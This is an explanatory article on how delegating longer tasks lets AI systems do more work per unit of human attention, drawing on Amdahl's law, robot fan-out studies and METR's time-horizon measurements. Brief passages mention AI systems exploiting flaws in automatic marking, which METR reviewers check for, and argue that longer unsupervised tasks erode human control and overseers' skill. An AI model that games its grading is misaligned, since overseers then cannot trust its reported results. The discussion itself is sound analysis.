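# Longer delegated tasks as a way to get more machine work from each human decision

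## How human direction limits the work of AI systems

With many AI systems, a person asks for something, such as a computer program or a review of the evidence on a drug, then reads the result and decides what to ask for next. An "AI agent" can take many steps by itself between instructions, but it also stops when it has finished and does nothing more until a person has looked at the result. The amount of work these systems can do therefore depends on how much time people have to direct and check them. One proposed remedy is to assign longer tasks, so that each instruction produces more work.

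### When a faster machine stops helping

Suppose one person directs one system and spends ten minutes on each task, six giving the instruction and four checking the result. The system needs fifty minutes to do the work. Each task then takes an hour, and the person has nothing to do for fifty minutes of it. With a system ten times as fast, the work takes five minutes, and four tasks fit into an hour. A further tenfold increase cuts the work to thirty seconds but raises the rate only to 5.7 tasks an hour. No increase in speed can raise the rate above six, because six tasks at ten minutes each fill the person's hour.

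Where finished work is already piling up, extra speed may not help. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents in hardware design, notes that finishing a design sooner does not bring forward its compulsory review if the design was already going to be ready before the reviewer was free.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers ran into the same limit in the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future lay in machines with many parallel processors. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work sequential and limit the speedup to five times, while cutting it to a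 third would allow about seven and a half times. Amdahl put the ceiling at five to seven times.

His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is the work of later writers, and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, gives it in this form:

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

S is the speed-up, the original time for the whole job divided by the new time. A share p of the original time was spent on work that can be made faster, and the remaining 1 − p on work that cannot. N is the factor by which the first kind of work speeds up; for Amdahl, it was the number of processors. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

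In a 100-hour project, one person might spend 10 hours deciding what to do and judging the results, while other people spend 90 hours carrying it out. The share of the work that an AI system could take over, p, is then 0.9. If the AI system does that share ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. At a hundred times faster, it takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. Even if the AI system's share took no time, the 10 hours of human direction would remain, limiting the speed-up to 10.

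Liang uses the same proportions for biology and argues that if a tenth of scientific labour is insight that has to come one step after another, a century's progress cannot take much less than ten years. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a stricter limit for high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision limits the whole operation to twice its present speed. The law applies equally when the machine's share is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* calculates that if a step takes 20% of the time, making it twenty times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

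The formula's limit applies only as far as its assumptions hold. It assumes that the human part stays the same size, but AI systems may also help people write specifications or find faults, which changes p. Real projects also do many things in parallel. Finally, the formula describes finishing a fixed job sooner, whereas Liang notes that a later result, Gustafson's law, considers the case where people with faster machines take on more work in the same time. For someone with a long list of things worth doing, the useful quantity is then how much work a day of human attention can keep going.

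### The throughput cap

A *delegation* is one handover of a task from a person to an AI system. It starts with the instruction and ends when the result is accepted or rejected. A *human decision* is an occasion on which a person gives an instruction, answers a question or judges a result, so a delegation with a check at the end involves at least two.

*Task length*, written T, measures the size of a delegated task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Running time* is the clock time for which the AI system works, which can differ greatly from task length. A task with a length of eight hours might have a running time of twenty minutes, or of two days if the system has to wait for slow tests. *Human time per delegation*, written h, is all the time a person spends instructing, answering, checking and correcting on one delegation.

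The *throughput cap* is the most machine work that people can start and check in a given amount of time spent directing. A person who directs for eight hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each delegation can make 32 delegations. If each has a task length of one hour, the cap is 32 hours of work a day. In general, the cap is the hours available for directing multiplied by T/h, where T is the task length and h is the human time spent on each delegation. The cap doesn't depend on running time, so a faster machine doesn't help someone who is already busy directing all day.

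Two AI companies report that human attention limits the work of agents in their own offices. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, a team that used coding agents to write all of a product's roughly one million lines of code calls human time and attention its "one truly scarce resource". Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, also identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reported for Fortune that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the delays in working sessions there. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the agents spent more time waiting than working, but notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. This reservation is fair, because an idle agent may cost very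 little, and a long queue for human attention is a serious loss only if the work in it was worth doing.

### Ways to get more from the same hours

People can try to raise the cap by directing more systems at once, spending less time on each instruction, or delegating longer tasks.

A person can direct more systems in the time they would otherwise spend waiting. In 2004, Olsen and Wood proposed a formula for search-and-rescue robots in *Fan-out*: the number of robots one person can direct equals activity time (how long a robot does useful work after a command) divided by interaction time (how long the person needs to deal with it). Nobody can drive two cars at once, because a driver steers for nearly all the time that a car is moving. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many. By this formula, a person who spends ten minutes directing each fifty-minute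 job can keep five systems running at once.

Adding robots raises output only until a person has as many as they can manage. After that, output levels off, and it can fall if the extra robots still need attention. More robots also make each interaction slower, because the person has to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the usual formulas overestimate how many robots people manage, and distinguished how long a robot can operate alone from how long its operator thinks it can. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several AI agents that share one person, where every answer delays the other tasks in the queue. It recommends penalizing each question according to the attention it takes.

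Spending less time on each instruction reduces h. Liang divides human effort into specifying the task, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces that an agent can handle, and each of these can take less time. Automatic tests can replace some of the checking, and standing instructions save a person from repeating themselves. OpenAI's team describes its job in similar terms, as designing environments and building feedback loops so that the agents work reliably. Halving h doubles the cap, but h cannot fall to zero while a person is still directing anything.

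The remaining way, and the subject from here on, is to delegate longer tasks, which raises T.

### The argument for longer tasks

An AI system that takes its goals from people starts work only after someone has made a decision, and people can make only so many decisions in a day. Those decisions lead to far more work if each one starts a week-long task instead of a ten-minute one. Longer tasks done without supervision along the way therefore need fewer human decisions per unit of work. This raises the limit on how much work AI systems can do, without requiring people to read faster or the systems to choose their own goals.

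A person who spends 15 minutes directing each one-hour task can delegate at most 32 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If the tasks grow to eight hours and each takes 30 minutes to specify and check, the person can delegate only 16 a day, but these add up to 128 hours of work. In Amdahl's formula, a longer task changes p, the machine's share of the original time, while a faster machine changes N, the speedup of that share. With one-hour tasks, human direction takes 15 of every 75 minutes, or 20% of the original time, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of five. With eight-hour tasks, it takes 30 of every 510 minutes, or just under 6%, and the limit rises to a factor of seventeen.

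That example depends on two conditions. First, the system must be able to finish an eight-hour task. Researchers express this ability as a time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds at a stated rate. Second, human time must grow more slowly than task length. In the example, human time was assumed to double while the task grew eightfold. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe how the second condition can fail. They imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic and can then reason for itself and run alone for a long time. Writing the orders might take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

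### Autonomy and the cost of errors

One objection is that delegating longer tasks itself increases an AI system's autonomy, meaning the range of choices it makes on its own. No instruction covers everything that comes up in a day's work. A system left alone for that day has to decide which of two readings of a request to follow, or whether a failed test matters, while a person checking in every ten minutes would have decided many of these points themselves. By one measure from robotics, the objection is true by definition. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level, so a system fit for longer unsupervised tasks is more autonomous. People who wanted to keep AI under human direction might lengthen its tasks a little at a time and end up with the autonomy they had meant to avoid. They may also lose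 their own skill. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares the overseers of automated systems to drivers following GPS directions, who come to correct fewer mistakes than they introduce.

The other objection concerns errors. A mistake in the tenth minute wastes ten minutes' work if somebody checks then, but if nobody checks for eight hours, the rest of the run may depend on it. Small chances of error also add up. Liang calculates that a system which gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a fault only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% a step the figure is 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows for no repairs, so a system that notices its own mistakes will do better. Finding the fault afterwards also takes work. When a system breaks a constraint after a long sequence of decisions, someone must reconstruct which decisions, observations and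 interactions contributed, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026). The time this takes counts towards h, and if h rises in proportion to T, the longer task brings no gain because T/h stays the same.

More frequent checks would partly address both objections. But every check is a human decision, and the point of delegating longer tasks is to need fewer human decisions.

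### Directed services and agents with their own goals

The argument matters most to people who prefer AI services, which do bounded tasks on request, to general agents that pursue their own goals. The standard economic case against AI services is that they are slower. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system whose every action needs human approval moves at the pace of the human, that this handicap grows as the machines improve, and that competitors will eventually drop the person even if the AI that takes over is worse in other respects. An agent that develops its own goals avoids this handicap because, as Liang observes, it needs no human specification. The throughput cap thus comes with keeping people in charge of what AI systems are for. If longer tasks raise the cap far enough, a firm or a government could have most of the speed and still set the goals. Otherwise, anyone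 who insists on human direction has to accept being slower than rivals who do without it.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people who participate in a process can delay it, but people can set its objectives, assess its results and watch for danger from outside without holding it up. Longer delegation moves a person from participating in the work to directing it from outside. Drexler limited the claim to basic research on AI technology and excluded applications that act directly on the world.

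## How longer tasks change the amount of machine work per decision

The ratio T/h in the throughput cap is the machine work that a person gets for each hour of their own time, or *work per human hour*. Since h may depend on how long the task is, it helps to write it as h(T):

$$\text{work per human hour} = \frac{T}{h(T)}$$

*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026), a theoretical paper on people working with AI agents, proposes almost the same ratio. It divides the human work that an agent saves by the time a person spends planning the task, answering questions while the agent runs and reviewing the result. A shorter instruction does not necessarily reduce this time, because the person may have to supply the missing information later by answering a question or correcting a mistake.

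T is harder to measure than h, because nobody did the task by hand. Loosmore warns that estimates of the work saved tend to be too high when the output looks plausible but is subtly wrong. The ratio is also only meaningful if the result is usable, since a person who rejects it has spent h and gained nothing.

T/h is also Amdahl's ceiling on the speed-up. Suppose someone could do a job alone in T hours but instead spends h hours directing a machine whose running time is negligible. The job is then done T/h times as fast, and a faster machine cannot improve on that. The earlier one-hour and eight-hour tasks had ratios of 4 and 16 but ceilings of 5 and 17, because the original job there included the directing as well as the work, which makes the ceiling (T + h)/h, or T/h + 1.

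### Fixed and growing human time

The gain from longer tasks depends on how h grows with T. The table compares a person who spends 10 minutes on every delegation with one who spends 10 minutes plus another 5 for each hour of task length.

| Task length | Human time if fixed | Work per human hour | Human time if growing | Work per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 min | 6 | 15 min | 4 |
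| 2 hours | 10 min | 12 | 20 min | 6 |
| 8 hours | 10 min | 48 | 50 min | 9.6 |
| 40 hours | 10 min | 240 | 210 min | 11.4 |

Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks raises the ratio from 6 to 48 if human time is fixed, but only from 4 to 9.6 if it grows. In the second case the ratio can never pass 12. However long the task, each hour of it still costs 5 minutes of human time, and 60 divided by 5 is 12. If a is the fixed part of the human time and b is the extra human time per hour of task length, then

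$$\frac{T}{h(T)} = \frac{T}{a + bT} = \frac{1}{a/T + b}$$

As T grows, a/T shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/b. The ratio reaches half of 1/b when T = a/b, which is two hours in this example. Most of the gain therefore comes while tasks are still short, and lengthening them from eight hours to forty adds less than two to the ratio.

For long tasks, halving the human time needed per hour of work raises the ratio more than halving the fixed time. For an eight-hour task, halving the fixed 10 minutes raises the ratio from 9.6 to 10.7, while halving the 5 minutes per hour raises it to 16 and doubles the ceiling to 24. Liang expects better agents to lower the human effort per unit of work without removing it, so some ceiling would remain.

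A longer task raises work per human hour as long as human time, h, grows by a smaller percentage than task length, T. This holds even if h does not grow linearly with T.

A person can also spread the fixed part over many runs of the same task. Suppose a weekly report would take a skilled person an hour to write, and delegating it takes an hour of setup plus five minutes to check each report. For a single report, delegation takes 65 minutes and saves 60. Over a hundred reports, the person spends 560 minutes and gets 100 hours of work, a ratio of 10.7. Loosmore therefore measures the work saved both per task and over a period. The saving lasts only while the instructions fit, and someone has to revise them when the data or the software changes.

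### Waiting for the machine

The speed-up reaches T/h only if the machine takes almost no time. If it works m times as fast as a person, its running time is T/m. When the person waits for it to finish, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{T}{h + T/m}$$

Suppose the machine is ten times as fast as a person and each delegation takes 10 minutes of human time. A task that would take a person one hour then takes 10 + 6 = 16 minutes, a speed-up of 3.75. An eight-hour task takes 10 + 48 = 58 minutes, a speed-up of 8.3. Work per human hour is eight times as high for the longer task, but the speed-up only slightly more than doubles, because the person spends most of the longer job waiting. If the eight-hour task takes 50 minutes to direct instead of 10, the speed-up is 4.9.

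The speed-up is always below both m and T/h. With short tasks, delegation can be slower than doing the work by hand. For example, a task that takes ten minutes by hand takes eleven minutes to delegate if directing it takes ten minutes and running it takes one.

The formula applies to someone who has nothing else to do during the run. If they can do other work, those 48 minutes don't count towards h, and T/h is the better measure of what they get for their time.

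### Work per decision and work per hour

*Work per decision* is machine work, measured as task length, divided by the number of human decisions it took. It often rises with work per human hour, but not always, because a decision can take anywhere from seconds to days.

Delegating longer tasks can increase the machine work per decision while reducing the machine work per hour of human time. Suppose a person delegates one forty-hour task instead of forty one-hour tasks. Each short task takes two decisions, an instruction and a check, and ten minutes of the person's time, so the person gets half an hour of work per decision and six hours of work per hour spent. The long task also takes two decisions, so work per decision rises fortyfold to 20 hours. But if the result is a large program that takes an eight-hour day to judge, and the instruction takes ten minutes, the person gets only 4.9 hours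 of work per hour spent.

Small questions can also make the two measures differ. If an agent asks ten questions during an eight-hour task and each takes 30 seconds to answer, the number of decisions rises from two to twelve, and work per decision drops from four hours to 40 minutes. If the instruction and the check together take ten minutes, the questions raise the human time only to fifteen minutes, and the ratio of machine time to human time falls from 48 to 32.

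The throughput cap depends on machine work per human hour, not per decision, because people's time is the limit. The number of decisions also affects how often someone must be available and how many chances they have to change the course of the work.

### Fan-out and neglect time

*Fan-out*, the number of robots one person can direct, comes from a similar calculation. It depends on *neglect time*, how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far, and on *interaction time*. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines interaction time as the average time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best performance.

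In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which they called robot attention demand. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time, which Olsen and Goodrich called "interaction effort" because they could not time it directly. If a person can interact with three other robots during one robot's neglect time, they can look after four robots in total.

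The 2004 formula of Olsen and Wood uses activity time (AT), which can include part of the interaction, in place of neglect time:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. If it works throughout, O is 1 and the formula gives the same answer as the earlier formula. An AI agent that is idle while a person writes its instructions or checks its result has an O of 0. For the earlier fifty-minute jobs with ten minutes of direction, the 2003 formula therefore gives six systems instead of five, because it also includes the system the person is dealing with.

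Olsen and Wood made the change after their first measurements of neglect time came out too high. They had placed robots at random in a simulated world and timed how long each kept going without help. Real users stepped in sooner because they saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle.

They then had groups of eight people race for prize money, each searching a simulated maze with up to 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around whatever they could sense nearby. The average fan-out was 1.46 for the simplest robots, 2.94 for the bouncing ones and 5.11 for the planners. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planners reached 9.09.

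The planners stayed active about 3.3 times as long after each command as the simple robots, and their fan-out was 3.5 times as high. Olsen and Wood calculated the effort per interaction by dividing activity time by fan-out, and it stayed close to 3 for every type. This resembles the case in which h is fixed and T grows. The conditions were favourable because every command consisted of dragging a marker to a new place and nobody had to review a large result. When people had to scroll on a smaller display, the effort rose by 25% to 46% and the planners' fan-out fell to 3.97.

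Fan-out counts busy machines, however, and a machine can be busy because it is slow. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting it to its target any sooner. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. Speed multiplied by the number of active robots, a rough measure of the ground covered, rose only from 7.6 to 8.0 because the people were already busy. With the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed raised this measure by only about 80%.

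For AI systems, neglect time corresponds roughly to the running time, T/m, and interaction time to h. One person can then keep T/(mh) systems running. Each does m hours of work an hour, so together they do T/h hours of work per human hour. In the example of eight-hour tasks, a machine ten times as fast as a person and ten minutes of direction, one person can keep 4.8 systems running at once, which together do 48 hours of work an hour.

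Loosmore writes that short runs let a person overlap tasks, while long runs force the person to do them one after another. That may be true when one task depends on the result of another. For independent tasks, the fan-out formula implies the opposite, because a longer run gives the person more time to start other systems.

### Waiting and switching

These formulas assume that the operator is ready as soon as a robot needs help, and that adding robots does not make each interaction longer, although in practice it does. Olsen and Goodrich thought the need to relearn each robot's situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do.

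Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With fifty-minute runs, ten-minute interactions and no waiting, one person can handle six systems. If each system waits an average of fifteen minutes for the person, the number falls to three.

Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most with some military or pilot training, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Including both kinds of waiting lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which aircraft armed and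 fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, so the percentages are predictions from measured times. Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalizing from the percentages.

Queues, switching and unnoticed waiting affect work per human hour differently. A queue leaves machines idle, but the person is working at full capacity. Switching adds to h and so lowers T/h. In this experiment, unnoticed waiting wasted the operators' time as well as the machines', because the operators were doing nothing else while the aircraft waited.

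AI agents can avoid some of these losses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that can carry on with the parts of its task that don't depend on an unanswered question. It can also keep searching existing records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer there. An alert can help people notice that a machine is waiting. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot could follow a series of waypoints by itself, people were slower to notice that it had stopped, but an alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

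*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes from mathematics and simulation that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out formula predicts, although other research finds the prediction too high. The formula uses average times, but real times vary. A likely explanation is that when several robots happen to run for longer than usual, an extra one gives the operator something to do. This is a reason to have a spare machine ready, but it does not make the operator's own work faster.

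### Longer tasks and more systems

Adding more systems helps only while the person directing them still spends time waiting. Longer tasks can increase how much machine work a person starts with each hour of directing, even if that person never waits.

In the earlier example of one-hour tasks, each task takes ten minutes to direct, and the machine works ten times as fast as a person. One system does 3.75 hours of work per clock hour, and the person is idle for six minutes in every sixteen. A second system fills the idle time and raises the total to 6 hours. A third adds nothing because the person is already busy all the time. If the tasks grow to eight hours and still take ten minutes to direct, the limit rises to 48 hours of work per clock hour, and it takes six systems to reach it. If they take 50 minutes to direct, the limit is 9.6 hours, and two systems are enough.

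Software developers already use waiting time to run several AI coding sessions at once. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of AI coding tools at a research organization, who typically started extra sessions while waiting for one to finish. Eight of them usually ran three at once. One, who ran five or six, described almost continually answering questions or redirecting the agents. Someone that busy has little waiting time left to fill, so a seventh session would probably add to the sessions waiting for a response.

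Long and colleagues also built a planning tool and a dashboard showing which sessions needed attention. In a test on short coding tasks, 16 developers completed 63% more tickets per unit of time with these tools and supervised about one more session at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Better displays can reduce the time lost to tracking and switching between sessions without making the work easier to judge.

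Using more systems also requires work that people can divide. Olsen and Wood observed that when one target is left in a maze and its location is known, three robots reach it no sooner than one. Likewise, a person cannot split eight hours of work among eight systems running at once if every step depends on the one before, but can delegate it as one long task.

When the work can be divided, the person can still delegate it as a whole and let the agent split it among other agents. Eight separate one-hour tasks at 15 minutes each take two hours of human time, while one eight-hour task takes 50 minutes if the fixed ten minutes are needed only once. The extra agents also shorten the running time. Loosmore expects some of the planning time to remain, because each subtask can raise something that the original instruction did not cover.

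## How long a task AI systems can finish, and how reliably

A longer task raises the throughput cap only if the AI system can finish it. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence on the abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier ones, because the newest systems could already do most of those. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

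The figure of a working week applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the systems did much worse on these. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every system was clearly below it.

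### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to describe the abilities of AI systems in human terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure begins with timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

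The AI system gets the same instructions as the people and works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or computing. It attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers then check suspicious passes in case the system exploited a flaw in the marking.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the system's results. Written in terms of task length, T, it is

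$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (T/H)^{\beta}}$$

H is the *50% horizon*, because a task of length H gives T/H = 1 and a 50% chance of success. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To find the *80% horizon*, METR solves the same equation for a chance of 0.8, which gives H × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The curve is so shallow that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires choosing tasks about a tenth as long.

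A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of finishing a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI system whose 50% horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

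### Difficulty and running time

A 12-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long a system can run. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The parts of a long task also have to be connected, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A person can still hand over all thousand problems in one instruction, which raises the throughput cap by a thousand hours of work even though the system needs only a one-hour horizon. But a system that succeeds on 80% of one-hour problems will get about 200 of them wrong, and someone has to find those errors.

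METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Someone who knows a program well might fix in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. Delegating the repair saves that person at most 30 minutes, so METR's task lengths can overstate T/h for the people most likely to direct the work.

Nobody helps the system during these tests, so the horizon describes a delegation with one instruction and one result. A system that can ask questions or receive corrections might manage longer tasks. In other ways the tests are easier than ordinary work, because the instructions are complete and the criteria for success are clear. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking.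 METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In keeping with this, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google far below estimates derived from METR's chart.

### How fast horizons have grown

In its first study, METR found that the 50% horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Its estimates then ranged from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, more than doubled that figure. Faisal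 gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November 2026 update, or about 110 days, which is between METR's two January figures.

The test set had too few long tasks to measure newer systems well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

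The figure for Opus 4.6 was already uncertain. METR first published 14.5 hours, then reduced it to 12 after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but does not take the exact number literally. She still finds the results on individual tasks impressive. She reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

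METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

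The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. If every task length were twice its correct value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time. Human times are also uncertain in the November update, since most of those in the new collection are estimates.

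Each doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from two to 30 minutes, but it rose steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On tasks like these, a person also gains little reliability by delegating three-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones.

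### Ord's constant error rate

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: for each minute that a person would need for the task, the system has the same chance of failing. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake at any of them could ruin the result. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

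$$\text{chance of success} = 2^{-T/H} = e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{H} \approx \frac{0.69}{H}$$

Here λ is the *error rate*, the chance per hour of task length that the system makes a mistake it does not fix. With a horizon of 12 hours, λ is 0.058, or just under 6% an hour. The system would finish half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Under this model, a run that has gone well for six hours of task length is as likely to go wrong in the seventh as it was in the first.

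In this model, the 50% horizon, H, determines the horizon T at any other success rate p by the formula T = H × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32H and the 99% horizon is about H/69. The table applies this formula to Opus 4.6 and compares the results with METR's curve, using a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

| Chance of success | Task length with a constant error rate | Task length on METR's curve |
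|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80%, and the two lower figures in its column come from extending the curve. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The last row is best read as showing how little anyone knows about high reliability.

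### Why the 80% horizon is so short

METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is less than a third of what a constant error rate predicts. Ord, who had assumed a constant rate, drops that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the error rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. Its parameter k equals 1 if the rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI system, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A falling error rate means more failures than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, and fewer on longer tasks.

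METR's data don't show whether a system becomes less likely to fail the longer it works, because they only record whether each attempt passed. The falling error rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce it even if the error rate never changed during any run. Suppose a system has a half-life of 100 hours on half of the tasks and two hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is then a little over eight hours. A single constant error rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours, but the true figure is 1.4 hours, because the harder tasks already cause many failures at short lengths. GPT-5's record of always passing some tasks and always failing others fits this explanation.

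If the mixture is responsible, someone who learns which tasks suit the system can safely delegate much longer ones than the 80% horizon suggests. If the error rate instead falls during a run, the early part of the work needs the most checking.

Some of the gap may also come from the way METR fits its curve. Systems occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and because the fitted curve treats such failures as almost impossible, a few of them flatten it considerably. METR tested this by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved Opus 4.6's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A constant error rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from the new 50% figure, so most of the gap disappeared. But the test counted real failures as successes, and a person who delegates many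 small tasks will encounter those failures. When METR instead corrected for noise in the task lengths, the 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and the 80% horizon was 76 minutes, still only about half of what a constant error rate predicts.

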